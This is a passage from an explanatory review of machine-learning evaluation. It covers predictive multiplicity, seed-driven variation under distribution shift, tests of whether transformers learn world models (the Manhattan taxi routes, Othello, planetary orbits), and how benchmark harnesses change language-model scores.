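where ε is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) discusses an awkward consequence for anyone trying to explain predictions: if many models fit well, it's unclear which one to interpret. Breiman suggested combining many good models into one, but there may be many equally good combinations too.

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with nearly equal scores give different predictions for individual cases. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) proposes two measures, both of which compare a chosen model with alternatives that score nearly as well. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single alternative differs from the chosen model. Ambiguity is the share on which at least one alternative differs. If ten alternatives each differed from the chosen model on a separate 2% of cases,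 the discrepancy would be 2% and the ambiguity 20%. In one real prediction problem, a model within one percentage point of the best gave conflicting predictions for 17% of individuals.

That 17% came from a search for the model that disagreed most. High accuracy also limits disagreement, because whenever two models disagree, at least one must be wrong. Two models with error rates of 3% can therefore disagree on at most 6% of cases. On cases like the test cases, models can disagree widely only where the outcome is hard to predict, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Even there, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the predictions of models with nearly equal scores may overlap so much that worst-case figures are misleading.

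In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) consider the Rashomon effect mostly an advantage, particularly for noisy tabular data. A developer with many equally accurate models can often choose a simpler or fairer one without losing accuracy, but needs some criterion besides the test score to make that choice.

### One hundred versions of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. They all started from the same pretrained BERT and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of those examples and the random starting values of a small classifier on top of BERT. Programmers usually control both with a number called the random seed.

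On 9,815 new sentence pairs from the standard data set, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also mostly agreed about individual pairs. All were right about 6,526 pairs and all were wrong about 526. On average, two versions gave the same label to 93.1% of pairs.

The researchers then ran a stress test called HANS, which checks whether a model relies on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails when the words change roles. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives the accuracy of the 100 versions on five kinds of sentence for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

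| What makes the rule fail | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Guessing would score 50%, so even the best versions were unreliable. The worst relied almost entirely on the shortcut. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared the internal representations of the ten best and ten worst versions and found that they differed mainly in the later layers.

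Pretraining adds further variation. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. They also measured how strongly each model associated various professions with women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and a model's test score poorly predicted it.

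### Corrupted photographs and an unfamiliar camera

The same team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model pretrained on far more images, varying the seed and the way they set the starting values. They tested both sets of models on heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

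| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Across 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained with different random seeds, accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on standard ones. Copies with slightly higher accuracy on standard photographs weren't reliably better on corrupted ones. Still, pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points, so most of the loss was common to all 50 copies. Picking the best copy would probably recover only about five of those points.

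The copies also disagreed much more about unfamiliar images. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 24.5% of standard photographs from the classes that ObjectNet covers, and on 50.9% of the ObjectNet photographs. BiT, a larger model with more pretraining, was more accurate, but disagreement between its copies still rose from 9.4% to 25.3%.

In a medical example closer to everyday use, the team fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. The training images came from four types of camera. The AUC varied more between copies on images from a fifth type than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was expected because the new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that the difference in size didn't explain all of it (one-sided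 p = 0.007).

Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration curves for each familiar camera but clearly different ones for the new camera. A "30% risk" at a clinic with the new camera would therefore mean different things depending on which copy the developer happened to ship.

D'Amour and colleagues have weaker evidence from a model for skin conditions. Accuracy on some skin types varied across ten copies of the model, but the variation was hard to explain by small samples for only one of the four types tested (p = 0.03). With four tests, one such result could easily be chance, and they call it exploratory.

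### Structural failure and underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which a model can't get the best possible score on the training source without using the wrong feature. One of their examples is surgical ink in pictures of moles. The doctor who marked a mole may have known something that the picture doesn't show, so the most accurate model for those pictures has to use the ink. Similarly, the detector that combined the lung shadow with the scanner's mark had a lower loss than the one that used the shadow alone. Retraining with a new seed wouldn't help in either case.

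With underspecification, a model without the defect could score just as well. The training data don't contain enough cases that separate the right feature from the wrong one. BERT's training examples probably included few pairs like the one about the doctor and the lawyer, so a version that handled word order correctly would have scored barely higher on the standard test.

Structural failures and underspecification need different remedies. Fixing a structural failure means changing the data or the task, and the repaired model may score lower on the original test. With underspecification, if developers have a stress test for the behaviour in question, they can train several models and keep the one that does best on it, without losing accuracy on ordinary cases.

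Retraining can reveal underspecification but can't rule it out. When models with equal scores vary widely on a stress test, the training procedure is underspecified. When they all fail alike, as the BERT versions did on passive sentences, the failure could be structural, or the training method could keep producing the same one of several equally good solutions. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that changing the seed explores only part of the set of models with near-equal scores.

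### How much of the variation is noise?

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) shows that retraining a model with many different seeds and keeping the one with the best test score is usually pointless. Jordan trained a small network on the CIFAR-10 images 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. At the longest, 64 passes through the data, the average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points.

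To test whether the higher-scoring runs had produced better models, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

The reason is that different runs make slightly different mistakes, almost independently from one image to the next. For example, 36.2% of runs classified a certain image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 22.0% of runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.8%. A model's test score is thus like the result of thousands of biased coin tosses, which varies by luck even if all the models are equally good. For n test images,

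variance of test accuracy between runs ≈ variance of true accuracy + V/n,

where V is the variance between runs in the result for a single image, averaged over all images. The second term alone predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The observed figure was 0.149, from which Jordan estimates that true accuracy varied by only 0.033 points.

For yes/no tasks, Jordan proves that V is half the average error rate, provided that among cases where a given share of runs answer "yes", "yes" is correct for that same share. The screening detector has a 2.2% error rate on 10,000 people, which implies that retraining would shift its measured accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points even if every version were equally good.

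Very small changes can produce this variation. Jordan multiplied a single parameter by 1.001 before training, and after 128 passes the resulting network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images. That is nearly the same as the 5.19% disagreement between networks trained with entirely different seeds. Fixing the image order or the other starting values therefore won't make two runs match unless everything else, including the rounding, is also the same.

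Jordan's result is consistent with the BERT and ResNet experiments. He found that fully trained models are almost equally accurate on cases from the training source, while those experiments tested such models on cases from other sources. In a similar check, D'Amour and colleagues found that the variation among their ResNet-50 copies was about what random errors would produce on standard photographs (p = 0.203), but significantly more than that on ObjectNet (p = 0.002).

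Jordan reports that his conclusion fails under distribution shift, though he doesn't know why. He estimated the standard deviation of true accuracy across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet. It was 0.034 percentage points for standard photographs, 0.071 for the replica test set built by Recht and colleagues, and between 0.18 and 0.26 for three collections that differ more from the training images, including ObjectNet and a set of sketches.

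His other exception is unstable training. When he fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 1,000 times on a small set of paraphrases, true accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. In that case, trying several seeds and keeping the best could produce a better model.

How much the seed matters under distribution shift therefore depends heavily on what the test measures. In both studies, the standard deviation for ResNets on ObjectNet was about 0.2 points, which few users would notice. For BERT, it was 17 points on sentences with the subject and object swapped. A broad average over unfamiliar cases can hide most of the variation in a particular behaviour.

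Seeds can also affect properties other than accuracy, without any shift in the data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a proof could guarantee that tiny changes to an image wouldn't alter the model's answer. For handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For the Mars Frost data set, the correlation was as low as 31.1%.

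### Equal AUCs, different patients

Two equally accurate models can make different predictions for the same person. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) trained ten neural networks with identical settings on Stanford's hospital records. The networks predicted which patients would need unplanned hospital care within 30 days, so that a care manager could contact those at highest risk. The overall metrics were stable across the ten networks, but the networks ranked the patients differently.

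The team measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and falls as more pairs of patients swap places. For emergency admissions, τ averaged 0.93, so two networks ranked about 3% of pairs in opposite orders. For diabetes admissions, τ averaged 0.59, so they ranked about 21% of pairs in opposite orders. Logistic regression, a simpler method, had a τ of 0.91 on the diabetes task. Only 701 of the five million examples used for development were diabetes admissions, which may explain why the networks' rankings were so unstable.

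The lists of highest-risk patients overlapped least when they were short, so if the care manager has time for only a few calls, the seed can determine who gets one. Averaging the outputs of several networks raised τ for emergency admissions to 0.98.

### Evidence from newer language models

Repeating the pretraining of a large language model is very expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small models. In one reassuring study, *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training generally went similarly across seeds, apart from a few outliers.

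*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that, for some abilities, models of the same size split into two groups depending on their random seed, with one group doing the task well and the other failing. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes this work as showing that the share of successful seeds rises with model size. An ability that seems to appear suddenly in a larger model may therefore have been learnable by a smaller one with a different seed.

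*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) also gives evidence that size helps models agree. It compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. After an early period of divergence, the larger models became more alike again, while the smaller ones never did. Agreement was weakest on infrequent tokens, about which the training data contain the least information.

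*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compared 278 language models that differed only in their pretraining seeds and reached similar pretraining losses. After identical fine-tuning on a new task, their accuracy on cases unlike the fine-tuning examples ranged from 7% to 50%. Neither pretraining loss nor accuracy on familiar cases, where the median was 89%, predicted which models would do well on the unfamiliar ones. For most of the models tested, changing the fine-tuning seed made much less difference than changing the pretraining seed.

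The random seed used in fine-tuning can affect a model's safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned several models on the same data with different seeds and found that harmfulness rose every time, though by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness scores of a Llama model with about a billion parameters ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. A single run would have shown that harmfulness rose, but not precisely by how much.

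*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a team that had been comparing training recipes on a 1,000-question benchmark without checking how much scores vary between runs of the same recipe. When the team changed only the seed, scores varied about twice as much as the 3.4-point margin of error for a test of that size. Independent errors like those in Jordan's experiments can't produce more variation than random sampling does. So if the two figures are comparable, some of the fine-tuned models were truly better than others, and anyone comparing one run per recipe could easily have mistaken a lucky seed for a better recipe.

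## Does accurate prediction show that a model has learned the structure behind its data?

Two models can have equal scores and still differ on unusual cases. Even a nearly perfect score may not show that a model has found the rules that generated its data, though it's hard to see how else it could be right almost every time. Researchers call an internal representation of a domain's states and rules a world model. For a program that gives driving directions, this would be a street map.

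The difference matters when the task changes. A driver with a map can find a way around a closed road, but one who has memorized a few good routes may get lost.

### A near-perfect score without any knowledge of the board

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect-4 to show that a high score can be weak evidence that a model has learned the structure behind its data. Two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column, so the state of the game is the number of disks in each column.

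Suppose a model ignores the game so far and picks a column at random. If the board has 1,000 rows, each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, so the share of states with no full column is

(1,000 / 1,001)⁷ = 99.3%.

Every guess is legal in those states, so this model would score almost perfectly on a test that checks only whether the next move is legal, although it has no information about the board. With the usual six rows, the same calculation gives only 34%.

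Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the rules if its next-step predictions allow all the legal moves and no others after every possible sequence. But a model that is nearly always right may still be far from recovering them, because its few errors may fall on the cases that require knowing the state.

Two boards might differ only in column 3, which holds 996 disks on the first and 900 on the second. If no column is full, all seven moves are legal on both boards, so a next-step test can't distinguish a model that tracks the difference from one that doesn't. But five more disks fit in column 3 only on the second board. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two states that really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from only one of them. That sequence can be much longer than one move, so a tester has to look further ahead.

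### Comparing whole continuations

Vafa and colleagues therefore propose two kinds of test. The compression test takes two sequences of moves that lead to the same state. A model that tracks the state should allow the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and finds the continuations that are legal after the first but not the second. Distinction recall is the share of these that the model also allows only after the first. Distinction precision is the share of the differences in the model's predictions that match real differences in which continuations are legal.

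A language model gives every move some probability, so the team counts a continuation as allowed if each move in it has a probability above 1%.

A model could pass either test alone without having learned the structure behind its data. The random Connect-4 player allows every continuation after every sequence, so its compression score is perfect but its distinction recall is zero. A model that treated every sequence as unique would have high distinction recall but a poor compression score.

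### The map of Manhattan in 2024

In the main experiment, the researchers took pickup and drop-off points from real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example listed an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, such as "N NW E". Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, learned to predict the next direction without access to a map.

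One model learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths with random variations that imitated traffic, and a third from random walks. The table compares older tests with the new ones. The "position readable" column comes from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a network's activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes before its output.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Position readable | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
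|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models do very well on the older tests, and the shortest-path model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But all three do badly on compression. The length of the test matters, since the random-walk model scored 100% when the test looked one move ahead and 50% with full continuations.

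The team also tried to rebuild the map implied by each model's directions, using 6,400 generated trips. To favour the model, their algorithm used real streets wherever the directions fitted them and added a false street only when a direction matched nothing. The random-walk model's map still had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. As a control, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's own error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so they ruled out the possibility that the model had learned a good map and only made occasional random errors when giving directions.

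The shortest-path model often failed when it had to take detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of its moves with other legal moves, the share of valid trips fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model was far more robust, with 97% of trips valid when 50% of moves were replaced and 74% when 75% were. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

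Some models can do well on these tests. Of two models that play the board game Othello, the one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 for compression and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00, although their scores on older tests were about the same. The new scores also predicted how well the models worked when their games were disrupted. With 10% of moves replaced at random, 97% of the first model's games stayed legal, compared with 5% of the second's.

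### Inside the random-walk model

A model can make a wrong turn because its map is wrong or because it misjudges its position on an accurate map, and the list of directions it produces may not show which. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, September 2026) examined the internal workings of the random-walk model to find out.

Averaging the model's activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracting the overall average gave each intersection its own direction in the network's 1,600-dimensional activation space. On new rides, comparing the activations with these averages identified the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

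To check that the model used this information, the researchers changed the taxi's location only in the model's activations. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the second's. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the move that was correct for the second intersection. It chose that move in 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections, and never without an edit.

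A model could represent every intersection without representing which streets connect them, so the researchers inserted one intersection's direction, fed the model a move and checked which other intersection's direction grew most. Out of 4,516 candidates, the correct neighbour came first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. Linear probes tested on intersections left out of their training identified the correct neighbour 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled answers.

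The model also had a "goal compass", a representation of the direction to the destination. Removing it left more than 99% of moves legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. The model therefore used different parts of its activations to stay on real streets and to head for the destination.

The rebuilt map looked bad even though the model's internal map was good. Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to localization, the model's tracking of the taxi's position. The model represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activation space, so their directions overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, another intersection can become more active, and the model may output a move that is legal there but not where the taxi is.

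This happened mostly on trips unlike those in the training data. The shortest route for a trip in the map-building test was typically 32 moves, compared with 9 for an ordinary training trip. The signal was especially weak when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of positions on ordinary trips and 5.4% on test trips, but they accounted for 57% of the cases in which the taxi left the street network.

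Losing track of position could also explain why the control with random errors produced a better map. If the model mistakes one intersection for another and continues correctly from the wrong one, the map-building algorithm may join the two with a false street. Errors inserted at random into a correct route wouldn't have that effect, because the rest of the route would still start from the right intersection.

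The low compression score has a similar explanation. In all 146 pairs of routes that the researchers inspected, the model's activations indicated the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. Those pairs failed later, during the continuations. The test samples 30 continuations after one route, and the pair fails if any move in them has a probability below 1% after the other route. If each continuation has 85 moves, and each of the 2,550 moves has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of falling below the limit, only about 8% of pairs would pass.

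When the two routes stayed the same and only the destination moved further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The score was therefore largely measuring how well the model handles a long onward journey, although it was designed to check whether the model recognizes a place.

### Which of the 2024 conclusions survive?

The warning about next-step accuracy survives, and later work supports it. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained transformers on the same random walks with four different training objectives. All four scored 100% on the next-turn test, but their other results differed:

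| Training objective | Next turn legal | Compression | Valid trips with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 100% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several future tokens, predicted separately | 100% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several future tokens, predicted jointly | 100% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next token and the model's own next internal state | 100% | 0.71 | 95% |

The last objective, which the team proposed, produced the rebuilt map closest to the real one. But a model's compression score was only a rough guide to its robustness. The model with by far the lowest score handled detours slightly better than the ordinary next-token model.

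The models are also still fragile. In the version of the detour test with the least convenient detours, Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk model made an illegal move on about a quarter of rides. These errors would matter just as much to a passenger even if the model's internal map was accurate.

The 2024 conclusion largely holds for the two models trained on shortest paths. The position averages reliably identified only 13% of intersections in one model and 17% in the other, and the probes for street connections also did poorly. The random walks covered many more kinds of route, which presumably forced the model trained on them to learn parts of the map that efficient routes rarely use. Both shortest-path models had a goal compass, however, which helps explain how they could plan good routes even though their maps were poor.

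The claim that the random-walk model had an incoherent internal map doesn't hold up, and the model's bad directions didn't justify it. Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Vafa and colleagues count a world model as recovered only if the model can generate exactly the legal sequences, and the random-walk model still fails that test.

Localization may not be the whole explanation. Beckmann's team tried to repair it by adding the correct position to the activations after every move:

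| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Long trips without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Trips completed despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

This repair prevented about two-thirds of the failures on long trips but only about a quarter of those with detours. It may have been too crude, or other faults may have contributed. Vafa and colleagues also report similar maps when the trips resembled the training data, and those maps are harder to attribute to unusually long journeys.

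### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from geometric patterns such as the ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained those patterns with a law of gravity that also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned Newton's law.

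They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only a sequence of positions for each. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

The team developed the inductive bias probe to find out what else the model had learned. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalize from a few examples in one way rather than another. A model that has learned a system's states should generalize according to those states when it sees a few examples of a new task that depends on them.

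A simpler experiment shows how the probe works. A walker starts at the first of five positions on a line and can step left, step right or stay put. The sequences "right, right" and "right, right, right, left" both end at position 3. The researchers randomly label each position 0 or 1, fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 sequences with the labels of their final positions, and record its answers for new sequences. They do this 100 times with different random labels. They then check whether sequences that end at the same position get the same answer, and whether sequences that end at different positions often get different ones. They don't grade the answers as right or wrong, because there may be several reasonable ways to extend the labels to new sequences.

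Both scores are 1 for a perfect result and 0 for an uninformative one. A transformer that always predicted a legal step on the line scored 0.48 for treating the same position consistently and 0.68 for telling positions apart. An Othello model scored 0.70 and 0.62, even though it nearly always made legal moves. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves hadn't made the Othello model more likely to generalize by the state of the board.

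A model that scores low on this probe can still have learned something useful. The team also trained models to predict whether a board had more black or white tiles. Training the transformer on Othello moves first raised its accuracy on this task from 75% to 96%.

The next-step test was misleading in Connect-4 because different states can allow the same next moves. This overlap also seems to affect what models learn. In both Othello and the line game, models tended to group such states together. A model trained to reconstruct Othello boards often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right.

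The random-walk taxi model also represents intersections with the same legal moves similarly, but it still distinguishes them. Beckmann and colleagues found that this grouping makes the model more robust, because confusing two such intersections still leads to a legal move. Grouping by legal moves is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a map.

For the orbits, the relevant state is the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The transformer generalized poorly by this standard, often giving similar answers for very different states. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, using the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system. It predicted the force at the other points badly.

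They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. Newton's law says that force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)),

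which doesn't include distance at all.

The problem with this comparison is that the force depends on the planet's mass, which the model can't infer from the positions it receives. The planet's acceleration towards a star of mass M is GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant and r is the distance between them, so it doesn't depend on the planet's own mass. A light planet and a heavy one can therefore follow the same orbit. A simple method recovered Newton's law from the true state in all five samples, but it had been given the masses.

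The study partly addresses the problem of missing masses. For each simulated test system, the fine-tuning data included two true forces, which together with the distances would determine the missing constant. The researchers also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its predictions again failed to follow Newton's law. The clearest evidence comes from our own solar system, where they scaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1. The mass then cancels, and the correct size of the force is (r_min / r)², where r_min is the planet's shortest distance from the sun. The model needed only the positions to calculate this, so missing masses can't explain its failure there. The strange formulas from the simulated systems probably make the failure look worse than it was.

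The team ran a smaller test on three general-purpose language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's position at 450 times, along with 10 of the force values, and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt called the values "outcomes" and didn't say they were forces. A model that knew Newton's law but didn't guess that it applied would have failed in the same way.

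### Grading the mechanism

A tester who can look inside a model can grade its mechanism as well as its answers. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) try this in *Beyond Accuracy* with a small language model that turns English requests into database queries. A typical request is "Pull up url from safekeeping copy". The database table is called "backup" and the column is called "website", so the model has to find the matching names in the schema, the description of the table that comes with the request.

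The researchers trained one copy of the model with schemas and another without. The copy trained without schemas couldn't have learned to look names up in them, but it still got 93.5% of table and column names right on new requests that came without a schema, presumably because it had memorized which names tend to go with which words. The copy trained with schemas got 99.1% right when it was given them.

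The mechanistic test uses 100 pairs of prompts that differ in one word of the schema. The researchers first check whether changing the word shifts the model's preference between two answers by at least a set amount. If it does, they copy the activations for the original word into the run with the changed word, one layer at a time, and check whether this restores at least 90% of the difference. Finally, they check whether the same layer works across examples. A model passes on a pair only if it meets all three conditions.

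The copy trained with schemas passed on 76% of pairs, and the copy trained without them passed on 59%. This 17-point gap is wider than the 6-point gap in name accuracy, but 59% is surprisingly high for a model that never saw a schema in training. One likely reason is that the first condition counts a shift in either direction, so a model can meet it by reacting to the word in the wrong way. The later conditions locate the reaction inside the network but don't test whether it's correct.

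An ordinary metric also separated the two copies better than the mechanistic test did. The copy trained with schemas got 94.0% of queries exactly right, while the other got 72.1%. Field-name accuracy had hidden this difference because it gives partial credit. Removing the schema revealed even more, because the copy trained with schemas then got no queries exactly right. The unfamiliar prompt format may have caused some of that drop, but the experiment required no access to the model's internals.

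### What inspecting the internals adds, and its limits

The taxi case is a better argument for looking inside a model. A model without an internal map needs training routes that cover more of the city, whereas one that loses track of its position needs training on long journeys, which Beckmann's team suggests for the random-walk model. Ranking models by behaviour alone can also be misleading. Some smaller random-walk models navigated better than the large one because they lost track of their position less often, although their internal maps were no better overall.

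But reading information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. In one of Beckmann's experiments on the shortest-path model, a trained probe identified the taxi's position 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a method based on averages. Yet the probe's directions were less effective at controlling the model's behaviour. When the researchers used them to change the taxi's position in the activations, the model chose the intended move in only 21% of cases, compared with 36% for the method based on averages.

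Even an untrained network can contain information that a probe can read. A linear probe predicted the latitude of intersections from the trained random-walk model's activations with an R² of 0.99, but it also reached 0.53 on a network of the same design with random parameters. A probe's result therefore means little without a comparison to an untrained network.

Editing the activations gives stronger evidence that a model uses the structure, but a failed edit is hard to interpret. As a smaller taxi model trained, the share of streets that passed the top-five version of the street-insertion test fell from 59% to 32%, while the probes got better at reading the street connections. Beckmann's team thinks the test became less suitable because it supplies only one past position, and the model normally uses several. They treat a pass as good evidence that the model has learned a street, but don't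 treat a failure as evidence that it hasn't.

Researchers also have to decide what to look for. Beckmann's team could search for 4,516 intersections because they had a map of Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues note that standard probes of Othello models give different results depending on whether researchers describe the board by tile colour or by whose turn it is. Their own method avoids this problem, but someone still has to specify the states. Nobody has a complete list of the states that a general-purpose language model should represent when it answers a medical question.

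The models in these studies are also small. The largest taxi model has 1.5 billion parameters and chooses among eight directions, and the database model has 33 million. Inspecting them took many separate experiments, and the inductive bias probe requires 100 fine-tuned copies for each test. Vafa's team couldn't fine-tune the three commercial language models because they were proprietary, and the full probe would have been too expensive, so the team judged those models from their outputs on five solar systems.

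## What does a language-model benchmark score measure?

Most people who test a commercial language model can see only its outputs. They usually judge these with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and a model's score is its ordinary accuracy, the share of its final answers that match the answer key. But a language model writes free text, so someone has to decide how to present each question, what software to run the model in and what counts as a correct answer. These decisions all affect the score. People often treat that score as a measure of something much broader, such as the ability to reason.

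### From free text to a percentage

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 word problems and asks for each answer as a number. A model answers 700 correctly in that form. On another 80 it finds the right answer but writes "eighteen dollars" instead of "18". It reaches the length limit before answering 40 problems, and it gets the other 180 wrong. A scoring program that requires an exact match gives the model 70%, and a more lenient one gives it 78%. If the tester raises the length limit and the model then solves half of the 40 unfinished problems, the lenient score rises to 80%, even though the model's mathematical ability hasn't changed.

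*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of their scoring. About a fifth required a structured format such as JSON, which is itself difficult for some models to produce.

The score also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose 800 of the problems take one step and the model solves 720 of them, while 200 take several steps and it solves only 60. It scores 78%. With equal numbers of each kind, the same model would score 60%.

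Benchmark designers often use whatever questions are readily available, which can narrow what the benchmark tests. The AIME mathematics contest bans calculators, for example, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that good results on AIME questions wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

### One model, two harnesses

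A harness is the program that sends tasks to a model and passes back its answers. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) cites evidence that repeating a benchmark with identical prompts can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and that switching harnesses can change it by more than 5. The effect of switching can be far larger on long tasks, because the harness determines how much of its earlier work the model can see.

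In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a model plays simple two-dimensional games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal as it plays. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on it. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarizes older messages instead of deleting them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

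ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later published results for GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps its reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six settings of how much the model reasons before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
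|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

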